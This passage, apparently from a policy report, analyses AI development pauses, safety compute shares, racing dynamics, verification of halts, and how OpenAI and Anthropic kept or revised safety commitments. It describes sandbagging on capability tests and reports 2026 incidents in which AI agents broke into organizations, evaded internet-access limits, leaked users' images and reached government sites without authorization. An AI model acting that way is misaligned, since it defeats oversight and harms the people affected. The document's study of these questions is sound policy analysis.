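Bostrom also argues that developers should commit to a policy that responds to evidence, because they won't know in advance how dangerous the system is. In one of his models, the true risk could be from 1 to 99 percent, and researchers run a new test each time they have cut the risk by another fifth. A system with a 20 percent risk passes each test four times out of five, so the tests are better at catching very dangerous systems than at telling a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent one. They still improve the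 outcome on average, because the developer waits longer when a system keeps failing and launches sooner when it keeps passing.

A trigger set very early can fail too. Bostrom warns that if a pause comes too soon, people may decide it was pointless and be less willing to pause when it matters. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* describes a technical version of this problem, in a case where productivity triples and half of the knowledge fades. If the monthly hazard must never exceed 15 percent, a 12-month pause works only if it starts between months 13.5 and 15.8. If it starts earlier, the developer learns too little to protect the final models, and by month 15.8 the hazard is about to exceed the limit. Under the stricter cap of 4.9 percent, no starting date works, because even an immediate pause would have to last almost three years.

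## Which is easier to adopt and to check?

A developer can adopt a larger safety share more easily than a pause, because it can take the compute from customers and still keep up with its rivals. A pause is easier to check, but only if safety research stops too, because it is easier for an outsider to tell whether a company has stopped training models than whether a project counts as safety research. In Gan's scenario, a pause of that kind leaves most of the risk in place.

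### What customers and developers lose

Extra safety work can reduce a developer's sales, delay its next products and use up its lead over rivals. Gan measures customers' losses with a monthly index of services, which is the square root of the product of model quality and the compute that serves customers. Each further cut of the same size in that compute therefore hurts customers more than the one before.

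In a pause, customers keep their compute but get better models later. The delay hurts them far more than giving up compute for a larger safety share would, because by the time the best models would have arrived, there would be a lot of compute to run them on.

| Policy | Services customers lose, as a share of their full-speed services during the takeoff period | Delay | Probability of catastrophe |
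|---|---|---|---|
| Safety share of 14.8%, paid for by customers | 11.5% | none | 58% |
| Safety share of 25%, paid for by customers | 25% | none | 46% |
| 12-month pause at the start, research compute to safety | 180–250% | 12 months | 15% |
| 12-month pause at the start, all compute to customers | 180–240% | 12 months | 57% |

The 57 percent figure and all the service losses except the 11.5 percent come from applying Gan's formulas. After each pause, the developer follows its full-speed path a year late and gives the spare compute to customers. The low end of each range assumes customers can't use a larger share of compute than they already have, and the high end assumes they can use all of it.

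Over five years, the pause with safety research reduces the services customers receive by a little under 6 percent, and the 25 percent safety share reduces them by less than 1 percent. The reduction is seven to ten times as large under the pause, which also removes about twice as much risk.

The index doesn't measure revenue, so a developer may see these losses differently. A company that had to spend all its compute on customers might earn more at first. Anthropic says that demand for compute has historically exceeded its capacity, so it could probably sell more. Taking the safety share from compute that serves customers cuts sales at once, but the next model still comes out on time, which companies seem to care a lot about. Gan infers from the registration statement for Anthropic's stock listing that the company values a unit of research compute more than the revenue it would bring in from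 customers.

A pause requires an even larger sacrifice if the developer also stops serving customers. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* includes a policy that puts all compute into safety research at first, and later all the compute that the delayed development path doesn't need. If the regulator has to plan for the least productive safety research at which this policy still meets its guarantees, customers lose all services for two years and 13 percent of services over five years. If safety research is as productive as in the baseline, the version of the policy that reduces services least puts all compute into safety for the first 7.5 months, and customers lose 4.1 percent of services over five years.

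### Who should give up the compute?

Gan supposes that a regulator limits how many services customers may lose, and asks which source of safety compute reduces hazard more per unit of lost services.

If the developer takes a percentage point of compute from customers, they lose that compute until the takeoff period ends. If it takes the point from capability research, the period ends later, so customers wait longer for better models. They also wait longer for the compute that capability research releases at the end, when Gan assumes the developer no longer needs it. How much this second wait harms customers depends on how much of the released compute they could use.

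Customers start with 45 percent of compute. If they could use 95 percent after the takeoff period, which is everything except the usual safety share, taking safety compute from customers would reduce cumulative hazard by 0.084 per unit of lost services, compared with 0.062 for taking it from capability research. Customers would then be the better source. If customers couldn't use more than 45 percent, taking the compute from capability research would reduce cumulative hazard by 0.111 per unit, and capability research would be the better source.

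Taking compute for extra safety work from customers is as good as taking it from capability research if customers would use 63.5 percent of compute after the takeoff period. Above this threshold, the compute should come from customers, and below it, some should also come from capability research. The threshold changes a lot when Gan changes the assumptions.

| Change from the baseline | Threshold |
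|---|---|
| None | 63.5% |
| Capability research gets 65% of compute at full speed instead of 50% | 97.4% |
| Capability research gets 35% | 46.6% |
| The pace of progress responds less to compute (*ε* = 0.3) | 98.2% |
| The pace is proportional to compute (*ε* = 1) | 41.1% |
| Three quarters of safety learning needs no dedicated compute, instead of half | 75.2% |
| Safety research is a tenth as productive | 38.2% |
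| Customers may lose 34.5% of takeoff-period services instead of 11.5% | 106.5% |
| Extra services lose value to customers more quickly | 239.9% |
| Extra services lose value more slowly | 42.9% |

A threshold above 95 percent means that capability research should give up the compute, however much customers could use. That happens when a cut in research causes little delay, as it does for a developer that already spends most of its compute on research, or when customers have lost so much compute that the next cut would hurt them badly. If safety research is weak, the extra time from slower development is worth less, and the threshold falls. The length of the takeoff period hardly affects the threshold, which stays between about 60 and 64 percent for periods of 9, 18 and 36 months.

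With the other baseline assumptions, more safety work should come from slowing capability research in every case once capability research takes more than 64 percent of compute. (The separate 63.5 percent threshold is for customers' share.) In early 2026, Anthropic spent 73 percent of its compute budget on uses other than serving paying customers, up from at least 62 percent in 2025. This suggests that it should slow capability research to do more safety work, but free users and internal use could bring its true research share below 64 percent.

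But a company that values research compute more than the sales it would lose will prefer to take safety compute from customers. The safety share that a company adopts most readily is therefore likely to be one that doesn't slow capabilities research.

### Slowing down alone

The AI Futures Project estimates that the US is four to eight months ahead of China in raw capability, but that China would need about a year to catch up if the US halted. The second figure is larger because much of China's progress comes from US work. Chinese companies train on the outputs of US models (distillation) and use algorithms that US companies discovered, so they would soon have nothing new to copy if the US stopped.

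*Agreements Have a Clock* expresses this as an equation in which the follower's pace is the sum of its own research and copying. Copying closes about 11 percent of the remaining gap each month. A follower six months behind initially gets 81 percent of its progress from copying. It has less to copy as the gap closes, so it takes 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. Gan fitted the equation to the AI Futures Project's estimates, so it explains the 12-month figure but isn't independent evidence for it.

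A single company that stops could have much less time, because its closest rivals may be other US companies with about as much compute. In the same paper, a follower that is six months behind the leader and has equal compute catches up in 4.4 months.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models this problem with three labs competing for commercial leadership. A catastrophe at any lab ruins all of them, but only one wins the prize, and arriving earlier improves a lab's chances. Each lab decides how much of its compute to spend on capability research. It will accept another month of delay only if the month is worth enough safety, which Gan calls the lab's hurdle:

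hurdle = *N* × *r* + *κ* × (*N* − 1) × *π*

*N* is the number of labs, here three, and *r* is the monthly discount rate, the 0.25 percent a lab loses by arriving a month later. The discount rate is multiplied by three because a delay by one lab removes only a third of the hazard that the same delay by all three would remove. The other term is the loss of competitive position. *κ* is how strongly a month's head start improves a lab's odds, set at 0.075, and *π* is the prize's share of what the labs are worth, set at one half.

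The hurdle is about 8.3 percent a month, so one lab would accept a month of delay only if the same delay by all the labs cut cumulative hazard by at least 0.083. If the labs chose a common rule together, they would accept the month for a cut of only 0.0025, because no lab would lose ground to a rival and the term for competition would disappear.

The racing labs get through the takeoff period in 18 months with a 75 percent risk of catastrophe. Under the common rule they would choose, they take 69 months and the risk is 6 percent. If the rule could add no more than a year, the risk would be 47 percent, with safety still getting only 5 percent of compute.

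A lab that restrains itself alone achieves much less than all three labs under the same rule, because its rivals only partly follow. The table compares the two cases. The labs would choose the lowest share, 0.06 percent, if they decided together.

| Restrained lab's research share of compute | Rivals' research share | Risk if one lab restrains itself | Risk if all three do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |
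| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |

In each case, one lab gets between 27 and 30 percent of the reduction in risk that a common rule would bring. Without enforcement, a promise by all three labs to slow down wouldn't hold either, because each would gain by speeding up again.

Racing also makes a safety share less effective. If every lab has to put 25 percent of its compute into safety but may divide the rest freely, the labs raise capability research from 50 to 75 percent and leave no compute for customers. They do this because safer models make speed less dangerous. The risk falls only to 53.6 percent, compared with 46 percent if capability research had stayed at 50, so the extra research cancels about a quarter of the benefit.

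That response is probably too strong. The labs in the model earn nothing from customers during the takeoff period, while real companies need the revenue. Gan also chose *κ* so that the racing labs would spend 50 percent on research, so the model can't show how much competition actually drives them. If the full-speed risk is 25 percent instead of 75, the hurdle falls to 1.7 percent a month, and competition accounts, on average, for less than half of the gap in risk between racing and a common rule.

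Gan describes other 2026 models that find competition a problem for safety. In a model by Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, two firms race under a shared risk of disaster. Permanent racing is sustainable if the risk is low but not if it is high, and pacing is harder to sustain if firms can hide their capabilities. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts those resources toward speed.

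A government can solve the problem among its own companies by binding all of them, but this leaves foreign rivals unbound. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, a cap on monthly hazard lowers the leading country's risk but raises the world's, because it slows the leader late, when models are very capable and the follower can catch up. Limiting AI research to older models has the same effect. Compute floors spread the delay more evenly.

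The AI Futures Project still favors domestic limits. Those limits would also slow China, because its companies would have weaker models to copy or steal, and the US could speed up again if China were about to take the lead. US companies can't yet protect their models from a determined government, so if they race ahead, China might get the same capabilities soon afterward. A slower pace would give US companies time to improve security.

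### Why a halt is easier to check

The AI Futures Project lists its four options for slowing US companies roughly in order of difficulty, starting with a temporary pause. Companies could use their compute only for *external inference* (running existing models for outside customers) and would have to leave the rest idle. An auditor would only have to check whether each workload serves an outside customer. Gan cites earlier work finding that cloud providers can tell training from inference and that monitoring chips can verify rules on large training runs.

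Companies could cheat in ways that look like serving customers. One could sell model access to an outside firm that uses it to generate training data and then sells the data back. It could also save customer conversations and train on them later. The AI Futures Project would bar companies from buying AI-generated data or training on customer data. It thinks harsh penalties, interviews and whistleblower protection might be enough to enforce this, but it would prefer auditors inside the companies with the same access as a privileged employee.

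The all-inference pause is this simple because it forbids safety research along with everything else. The AI Futures Project would like to include a minimum for safety research, but says this would be more complicated because auditors would have to separate safety work from capability work. In the cost table above, the risk is 57 percent without that minimum and 15 percent with it. A pause that gets most of the possible benefit therefore has nearly the same verification problem as a safety share.

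An auditor can check that a company has stopped training, but a conditional pause also requires someone to establish first, through tests, that the model is dangerous enough to require a pause. A company that wants to keep training has a reason to *sandbag*, meaning to make its model do badly on those tests. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect this by training the model further on the tested tasks to bring out hidden ability, and by using AI systems to search the company's research for signs that it had trained the model to underperform.

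If the trigger is an estimate of risk instead of a test score, much more depends on the assessors' judgment. Companies would press them to call their models safe, and a government could use the assessments to punish a company it disliked. Compute rules leave less room for such pressure and abuse because they apply equally to every frontier company, and it is easier to prove that an official ignored a violation.

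A halt between countries is harder to check, and it gets harder over time. If the US and China both stop capability research while their compute keeps growing, a country that secretly restarts can reach the frozen frontier sooner the longer the pause has lasted. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the time the trailing country needs to catch up falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 5.7 months after two years. Inspectors then have to find violations faster, which costs more, and eventually monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to one of the countries.

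In Gan's example this happens after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to 31.8 months, and doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. If both countries also commit to safety research that the other can verify, the agreement lasts 25.5 months. These durations depend on assumed values for what each country gains and what monitoring costs, but they suggest that the five-year pause that the AI Futures Project proposes in its plan for an international agreement would need cheaper monitoring or limits on the growth of compute.

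### How to check a safety floor

Because safety and capability work are hard to tell apart, the AI Futures Project wants auditors to check whether a company has published its work instead of what the work was for. The plan has four steps:

1. The government sets a low floor, such as 5 percent of compute.
2. Companies publish the results of everything they run on that compute, and the code as well. The government approves some exceptions in advance, such as code that would reveal a model's architecture.
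3. Researchers who want to withhold more appeal to outside auditors, who decide case by case. The auditors can see the full records of the safety work and make sure that companies publish any capability progress.
4. Once the arrangement seems to work, the government raises the floor to something like 25 percent.

A company could also meet the floor by donating compute to AI safety nonprofits. The AI Futures Project suggests starting with a trial floor of about 5 to 20 percent, because the details of the publication rules need testing.

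A publication requirement discourages companies from using this compute for capability research, but it also discourages them from testing their newest algorithms, which may need testing most. For example, Anthropic's researchers could easily publish a study of small open models. They would have more to lose by publishing everything about how an agent retrained an unfinished Claude model, even though that research is closer to the problem that matters.

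Exceptions to the publication rule can relieve this problem, but each one weakens the rule. If auditors let a company withhold part of its code, they have to judge whether the hidden part advances capability, which the rule was supposed to spare them. The AI Futures Project says it is unsure how best to strike the balance.

Publication also doesn't show that the research is any good. A company could pass an audit by filling its required safety share with large, routine experiments that teach nobody anything. Other researchers could notice and complain, which is some protection, but the regulator would need a standard for useful research to judge their complaints.

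The AI Futures Project describes an alternative that it considers competitive with its own plan. Companies would keep their safety research private, and auditors would verify that the required compute went to safety. The auditors would also estimate how much each company would gain by using any capability findings in its frontier models, and the government would adjust the minimum safety share accordingly. Companies could test their best systems under this arrangement, but auditors would need much more expertise and access.

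A promise about labor would be harder to check than one about compute, because agents can switch between safety and capability work quickly and an auditor would have to read their work to classify it. Companies don't yet keep good records of their compute either. Anthropic says it plans and assesses compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload", according to Gan.

### What an outsider has to observe

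*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* lists what a regulator would need to see to enforce each of several rules. The table adds conditional pauses and the ways a company could get around each rule.

| Measure | What an outsider has to observe | How a company could get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Pause, all compute to customers | That no compute trains or improves models | Stockpile training data beforehand, or buy it back from a supposed customer |
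| Pause with safety research | That capability research has stopped and that safety compute does safety research | Relabel capability research as safety research |
| Safety floor | How the company classifies its compute, and its published safety research | Relabel research, run uninformative experiments, or claim too many exceptions |
| Older models only for AI research | Which model does capability research | Describe the newer model's work as testing or monitoring |
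| Cap on monthly risk | The hazard, as third parties assess it | Press assessors for low estimates |
| Conditional pause | Whether the model has crossed the threshold, whether the safeguards are ready, and whether work has stopped | Make the model underperform on tests, or overstate the safeguards |

A company that relabels 10 percentage points of its research labor from capabilities to safety can report a large increase in its safety share without changing any of the work. To fake an all-inference pause, it would have to hide training, which is a larger and more visible activity than relabeling.

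Auditors' access matters as much as the choice of rule. Auditors could work from public information, send the company questions, have the same access as an employee or be stationed inside the company. The AI Futures Project thinks embedded auditors and government enforcement would be enough within the US. Stronger tools include software that proves what a computer has run and network taps that show how a data center uses its chips, though the taps could expose customers' private data. Rival governments would need sturdier hardware versions of these tools to check each other, because they can tamper with data centers in ways that a company probably wouldn't.

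### Who supports what

Support for pacing grew in the second half of 2026, but most of it is for oversight or for being able to slow down later. Pacing the Frontier, the July letter from AI company employees, asked for the tools to slow development, a request that people can support without wanting a slowdown now.

According to *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Dario Amodei argued in his September essay that slower capability gains could provide an extra year or two for alignment, interpretability and testing. On November 30, he announced that Anthropic would delay the main training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, until January. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that he attributed the delay to stricter safety requirements, not to an incident. Dozens of engineers had already moved from capability work to security, safety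 and monitoring, and more than 100 other employees were moving. Smaller research projects continued.

Amodei also proposed principles for a federal law. Companies would have to assess risks before each training run and before using a model internally, a regulator could ban the release of a model that was too dangerous, and independent assessors would work inside companies. Hours later, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become. These proposals are closer to a threshold than to a safety share.

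On September 29, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed a much weaker set of commitments, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check those controls, hire an independent auditor and put a board committee in charge of oversight. Gan notes that the accord has no penalties or limits on speed. It also sets aside no compute for safety research. In Gan's model, the accord doesn't slow the race because each lab gains as much as before from speeding up, though better audits could lower the risk in ways the model leaves out.

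Seven companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, signed a French-led call on November 9. They pledged to disclose known risks and plan ways to interrupt their models, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). The French announcement gave no timetable or sanctions. Companies need a way to interrupt a model in order to withdraw it, but having one doesn't commit them to stop training.

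Some want to go much further, and others not as far. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), an issue of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, reported the launch of Team Human, a public campaign for an international agreement to slow AI. The US government has kept to self-regulation, which is how Duball describes the accord in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Opponents of a slowdown can argue that whoever stops loses ground to a rival who doesn't, and that customers lose services. Both losses occur in Gan's scenario.

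### Who could require it

The AI Futures Project believes that the US government could already, with little preparation, require companies to slow down, though some of the group's proposals might need approval from Congress. An agency that can compel audits might also need a new law. The group mentions the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industrial production for national defense, as a way to control the supply of compute. Controlling the supply is different from telling a company how to divide the compute it has, and the proposal doesn't specify which existing law would allow a compute floor. The group thinks that state governments, or the companies acting together, might be able to enforce some of the measures instead.

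An agreement among companies raises antitrust questions. The accord's signers plan to meet regularly to set safety standards, and Gan cites a law firm's warning that this could cause antitrust trouble. The Justice Department judges qualifying joint ventures and standard-setting by weighing their benefits against the harm to competition. Gan thinks it makes sense to treat standards for research pace differently from agreements on prices or output, but says the model doesn't prove that an antitrust exemption would be harmless. A pact to shift compute from research to customers would delay better products, so it could be harder to defend than an agreement to publish safety research.

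The accord's signers wrote that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. If Congress did that, audits would become mandatory, but each company would still choose its own safety share and speed.

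## Which commitments have companies kept?

AI companies have kept narrow, near-term promises more reliably than broad ones. According to people who knew its safety team, OpenAI never delivered the compute it pledged in 2023. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, having never announced a pause under it. Both companies still halted some work later that year, mostly after incidents and without a written rule requiring it.

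### OpenAI's 20 percent

OpenAI made its four-year pledge in July 2023, when it set up its Superalignment team under its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the researcher Jan Leike. The announcement gave no yearly schedule for the 20 percent, which left the amount open to argument. Suppose the chips OpenAI had secured could do 100 units of work a year. Setting aside a fifth of them for four years would give the team 80 units, while a one-time budget of a fifth of one year's work would give it 20. OpenAI could have called either one 20 percent.

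In May 2024, Sutskever and Leike left and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute. A few days later, *Fortune* reported that OpenAI had never provided the promised share, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team. They said the company's leaders repeatedly turned down requests for more chips, even though the team's total never came close to 20 percent. The sources were anonymous and some may have had a grievance, but their account is consistent with the public statement by Leike, who had run the team.

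OpenAI changed the pledge in its reply. Altman first said that Leike was right and that the company had a lot more to do. In the summer of 2024, after several US senators asked whether OpenAI would honor the pledge, he wrote that it would allocate at least 20 percent of its computing resources to safety efforts across the whole company. OpenAI told the senators that it had never meant the commitment for a single team.

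The new version is more generous in one way, because it covers all of OpenAI's compute and not only what the company had in 2023. But it is much easier to meet, because the original compute was for aligning superintelligence, while "safety efforts" can include ChatGPT filters, pre-release tests and other work the company would do anyway. Altman gave no figures for how much compute either kind of work had received. The original four years end in July 2027, so OpenAI could still argue that it has time left, but the team that was going to use the compute no longer exists.

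### What Anthropic promised to halt

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, before any other company had a framework of this kind. The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, with stricter ones for more dangerous models. The company described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail. Anthropic (2026) says it deliberately left ASL-4 and above largely undefined and hoped to define them once it knew more.

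Anthropic originally committed to stop if a model needed safeguards that weren't ready. PC Gamer quotes the wording, under which Anthropic's system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" when scaling outpaces the safety procedures.

Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, their analysis for the research organization GovAI, that the promise allowed exceptions from the start. At first, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version on, it could do so if a rival had passed, or was about to pass, one of the danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have to invest in making the case for regulation to the US government.

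The table lists the revisions that matter for the halt. Most come from the changelog in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

| Version | In force from | Change that matters for the halt |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 19, 2023 | Promise to pause if safeguards fall behind |
| 2.0 | October 15, 2024 | Same promise, wider exit; Anthropic argues that a model is far from a threshold instead of running fixed tests |
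| 2.1 | March 31, 2025 | No more promise to define the next level's tests in advance |
| 2.2 | May 14, 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0 | February 24, 2026 | No more general promise to pause; the remaining delays depend on rivals |
| 3.1 | April 2, 2026 | Statement that Anthropic remains free to pause in other cases |
| 3.4 | July 8, 2026 | Narrower definition of the AI research threshold behind the remaining delays |

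Anthropic kept much of the policy while it lasted. It activated ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, mainly to guard against chemical and biological weapons, and says the policy led it to build better filters for dangerous content. But earlier that month it had loosened the ASL-3 security standard. Anthropic explained that the misuse it feared was more likely to come from many users getting around the safeguards than from an employee stealing the model.

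On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) also lists where it fell short in the first year. It finished one round of evaluations three days late, left some basic prompting techniques out of its tests, and in one domain did not design the tests to show the safety margin that the policy required. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. It then extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six and replaced the fixed margin with a general requirement, which made the second version of the policy easier to comply with.

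On February 10, 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its AI R&D-4 threshold, which was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level, remote researcher at the company. But it said that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. If a model had crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have had to make a written case that it had reduced the resulting risks to an acceptable level. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy removed both the threshold and the requirement.

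### When Anthropic still foresees a delay

Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic promises on its own to keep protections against chemical and biological weapons at least as strong as ASL-3. It moved stronger measures, such as security against theft by the most capable states, to the list of recommendations. Williams and Freund stress that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place.

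Two situations still commit the company to a delay, and both concern a "highly capable" model:

- Anthropic has such a model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It will then delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only as long as it believes it has a significant lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument of this kind. It will then delay until its own safeguards are as good as theirs.

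A third commitment applies when a single competitor adopts a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost. Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything.

These conditions are hard to meet. Amodei wrote in November that the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic would seldom have clear evidence of the lead that the first case requires. The second case doesn't apply if even one competitor is careless. The policy therefore contains no commitment to delay in a close race with at least one reckless company, which is the situation many people worry about most. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider pausing" in other cases too.

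Under version 3.4, a model qualifies as "highly capable" if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at up to five times their cost. It also qualifies if AI progress is running at twice its earlier rate, plausibly because of automated research, and the trend is likely to accelerate further. Anthropic clarified in July that it would not count a case where AI greatly speeds up progress, but only enough to offset a slowdown from other causes.

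### The goals and reports that replaced the rule

Anthropic now publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap and a series of Risk Reports in place of the general promise to pause. The roadmap lists dated goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic calls them public goals that it will grade itself on, rather than hard commitments.

Anthropic's record on these goals is good so far. By April 2026, it had started the ambitious security research projects on the list and finished an internal report on data retention. It also promised to develop, by January 1, 2027, an automated method for finding jailbreaks that would do at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty program, which pays outsiders to find them. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that Anthropic finished this work on October 6. Anthropic graded its own progress, and it had chosen goals it expected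 to reach, with "moderate confidence" in this one.

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, which must cover the overall danger from its models, including some that only its staff use. If the company goes ahead partly because rivals would impose similar risks anyway, it must explain this, and its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must approve the report. A report needs an outside reviewer only when it covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information.

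Anthropic has since both strengthened and weakened this system. In April it gave the trust the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. In July it began requiring that complete reports be shared with at least 200 employees, instead of all staff with regular clearance. Williams and Freund think the reports add real transparency, particularly about internal models, but that Anthropic will still be "grading its own homework".

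It is less clear whether Anthropic and OpenAI have kept a later promise. In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company with an employee's access, and OpenAI promised the same. Anthropic has begun working with evaluators, but the blogger thezvi argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies haven't given them full employee-like access because they also want to protect their trade secrets.

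### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic gives three reasons for dropping the old rule. Testing methods couldn't establish for certain whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can't argue that the risk is low, but passing doesn't prove that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but stronger models existed by the time the trial ended.

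The US government was also less interested in safety than Anthropic had expected. The company had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and rivals to act, and it now calls this a long-term project. Finally, some of the stricter safeguards looked impossible for one company to achieve alone. Anthropic cites a report in which the think tank RAND concludes that security against the most capable states is "currently not possible" and will probably need help from national security agencies.

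Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 loosely enough that it would always comply, but it says this would have undermined the policy's intent. It also argues that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor reported that an executive told TIME it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

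Karnofsky helped develop if-then commitments while working with METR, and later joined Anthropic and led the rewrite. He defends it partly by arguing that nobody knows enough years in advance to choose binding rules well, and that Anthropic had chosen some of its own badly. The old rule also gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so could lead to very costly safeguards or a pause. He notes that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, but accepts that it was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself.

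### The critics' case

Much of the criticism is about the impression that the policy bound Anthropic. In thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that it did. In an earlier discussion, someone complained that the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher at the company, answered that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic evidently hadn't read the policy.

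Habryka thinks Anthropic gained a great deal from this, because people who would otherwise have objected to its work left it alone. He calls the old rule unworkable, says the company should never have published it, and doesn't want it back. But he also thinks people should hold a company to account when it breaks a promise, even one it was right to abandon. The AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky said he had never believed in the policy and asked only that others learn from the outcome.

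thezvi agrees that announcing the change early was better than breaking the rule silently later. His sharpest objection concerns who goes first. Under the second version, Anthropic could lower its safeguards only if another developer was already reaching a threshold without equivalent ones, so that Anthropic would add little risk. Under the third, it may be the first to reach a dangerous level. He also expects the change to make other companies less willing to bear costs for safety.

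Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic, replied that the company had misjudged how favorable the political environment would be by now. He said the new commitments still had some force because outsiders could check more of them.

Williams and Freund were initially close to the critics but became more positive. They see three options for a company that can't meet its own standard while rivals race ahead: pause and fall behind, invoke the escape clause and argue that its extra risk is small, or drop the promise and explain why. They prefer the last. They had always doubted that Anthropic would actually pause, but they acknowledge a loss, since a published report can't convey the seriousness of the danger to the public as a real pause would have.

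The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether a promise is worth anything if the company probably won't keep it. The old rule did get Anthropic to build safeguards, possibly because employees believed in the pause. If so, admitting that the pause was unlikely weakens the incentive. Anthropic is relying on public goals to provide a similar incentive.

### The halting rules at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

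The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework still contains the halt at the "Critical" level, which doesn't depend on OpenAI having a lead. The company may relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but it first has to confirm that the danger has changed, announce the adjustment and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. This is close to the exception in the second version of Anthropic's policy. OpenAI starts from the strict rule and has to justify an exception, whereas Anthropic now starts from the weaker rule and adds a delay in special cases.

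Google DeepMind has been less definite about stopping. In its first framework, from May 2024, the company said that if a model reached a warning threshold before the safeguards were ready, it would either pause further development or deployment or take other steps, such as designing more precise tests. By September 2025, it was presenting some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, because they would do little good if only one company adopted them.

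In the same update, Google DeepMind extended its safety reviews, which had applied to releases, to large-scale internal use of models that could speed up AI research. Its rule for stopping is looser than OpenAI's, but it now covers the copies of a model that write code for the model's successor.

### What the companies halted in 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI each stopped some work in the second half of 2026. The table gives the scope of each halt and the events that came before it.

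| Announced or reported | Company | What stopped | How long | What came before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 18 | OpenAI | Some training of its latest models | Two weeks; the largest planned run restarted on August 28 | The Hugging Face attack, and early evidence that Astra might be at the Critical level |
| August 31 | Anthropic | Outside cyber evaluations and its riskier training environments | Several weeks | Claude models had broken into three organizations during tests |
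| By September 25 | OpenAI | Training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models | Unclear on December 1 whether it had ended | An agent had evaded limits on internet access |
| September 28 | OpenAI | The planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No end date | Its researchers had raised safety concerns |
| November 30 | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model and the general release of new advanced models | At least six weeks for the pretraining | A new, stricter safety standard; no incident, according to Amodei |

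OpenAI's August halt covered *reinforcement learning*, in which a model improves by trying tasks and getting rewards, on models it was preparing for release. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that the company also shifted resources to safety. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons for slowing down. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test in July, and Astra, then unreleased, had shown signs of reaching the Critical level for cyberattacks.

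The second ground comes from OpenAI's written framework, so this halt is the closest of the five to a conditional pause. But the company acted on early evidence, before it had decided that the model had crossed the threshold. It made that decision on September 1 and began releasing Astra to selected customers two days later. The release is compatible with the framework if the safeguards were ready by then, since a halt at the Critical level lasts only until they are specified. Still, the strictest level in OpenAI's framework delayed the company by a few weeks, and the company kept most of the freed chips in use on other models.

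OpenAI's September pause was wider and directly followed an incident. According to Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi*, an agent on a search task had found a gap in its internet restrictions, reached a public chatbot service and leaked users' images. Agents had also gained unauthorized access to government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards. This promise has the form of a conditional pause, but OpenAI set the condition after the incident, and outsiders can't tell whether the company has met it.

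Altman and Brockman now cite the September pause as evidence of what OpenAI will give up for safety. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), they say the pause hurt the company competitively and that they chose it without knowing whether other labs applied comparable standards. They did not quantify the harm.

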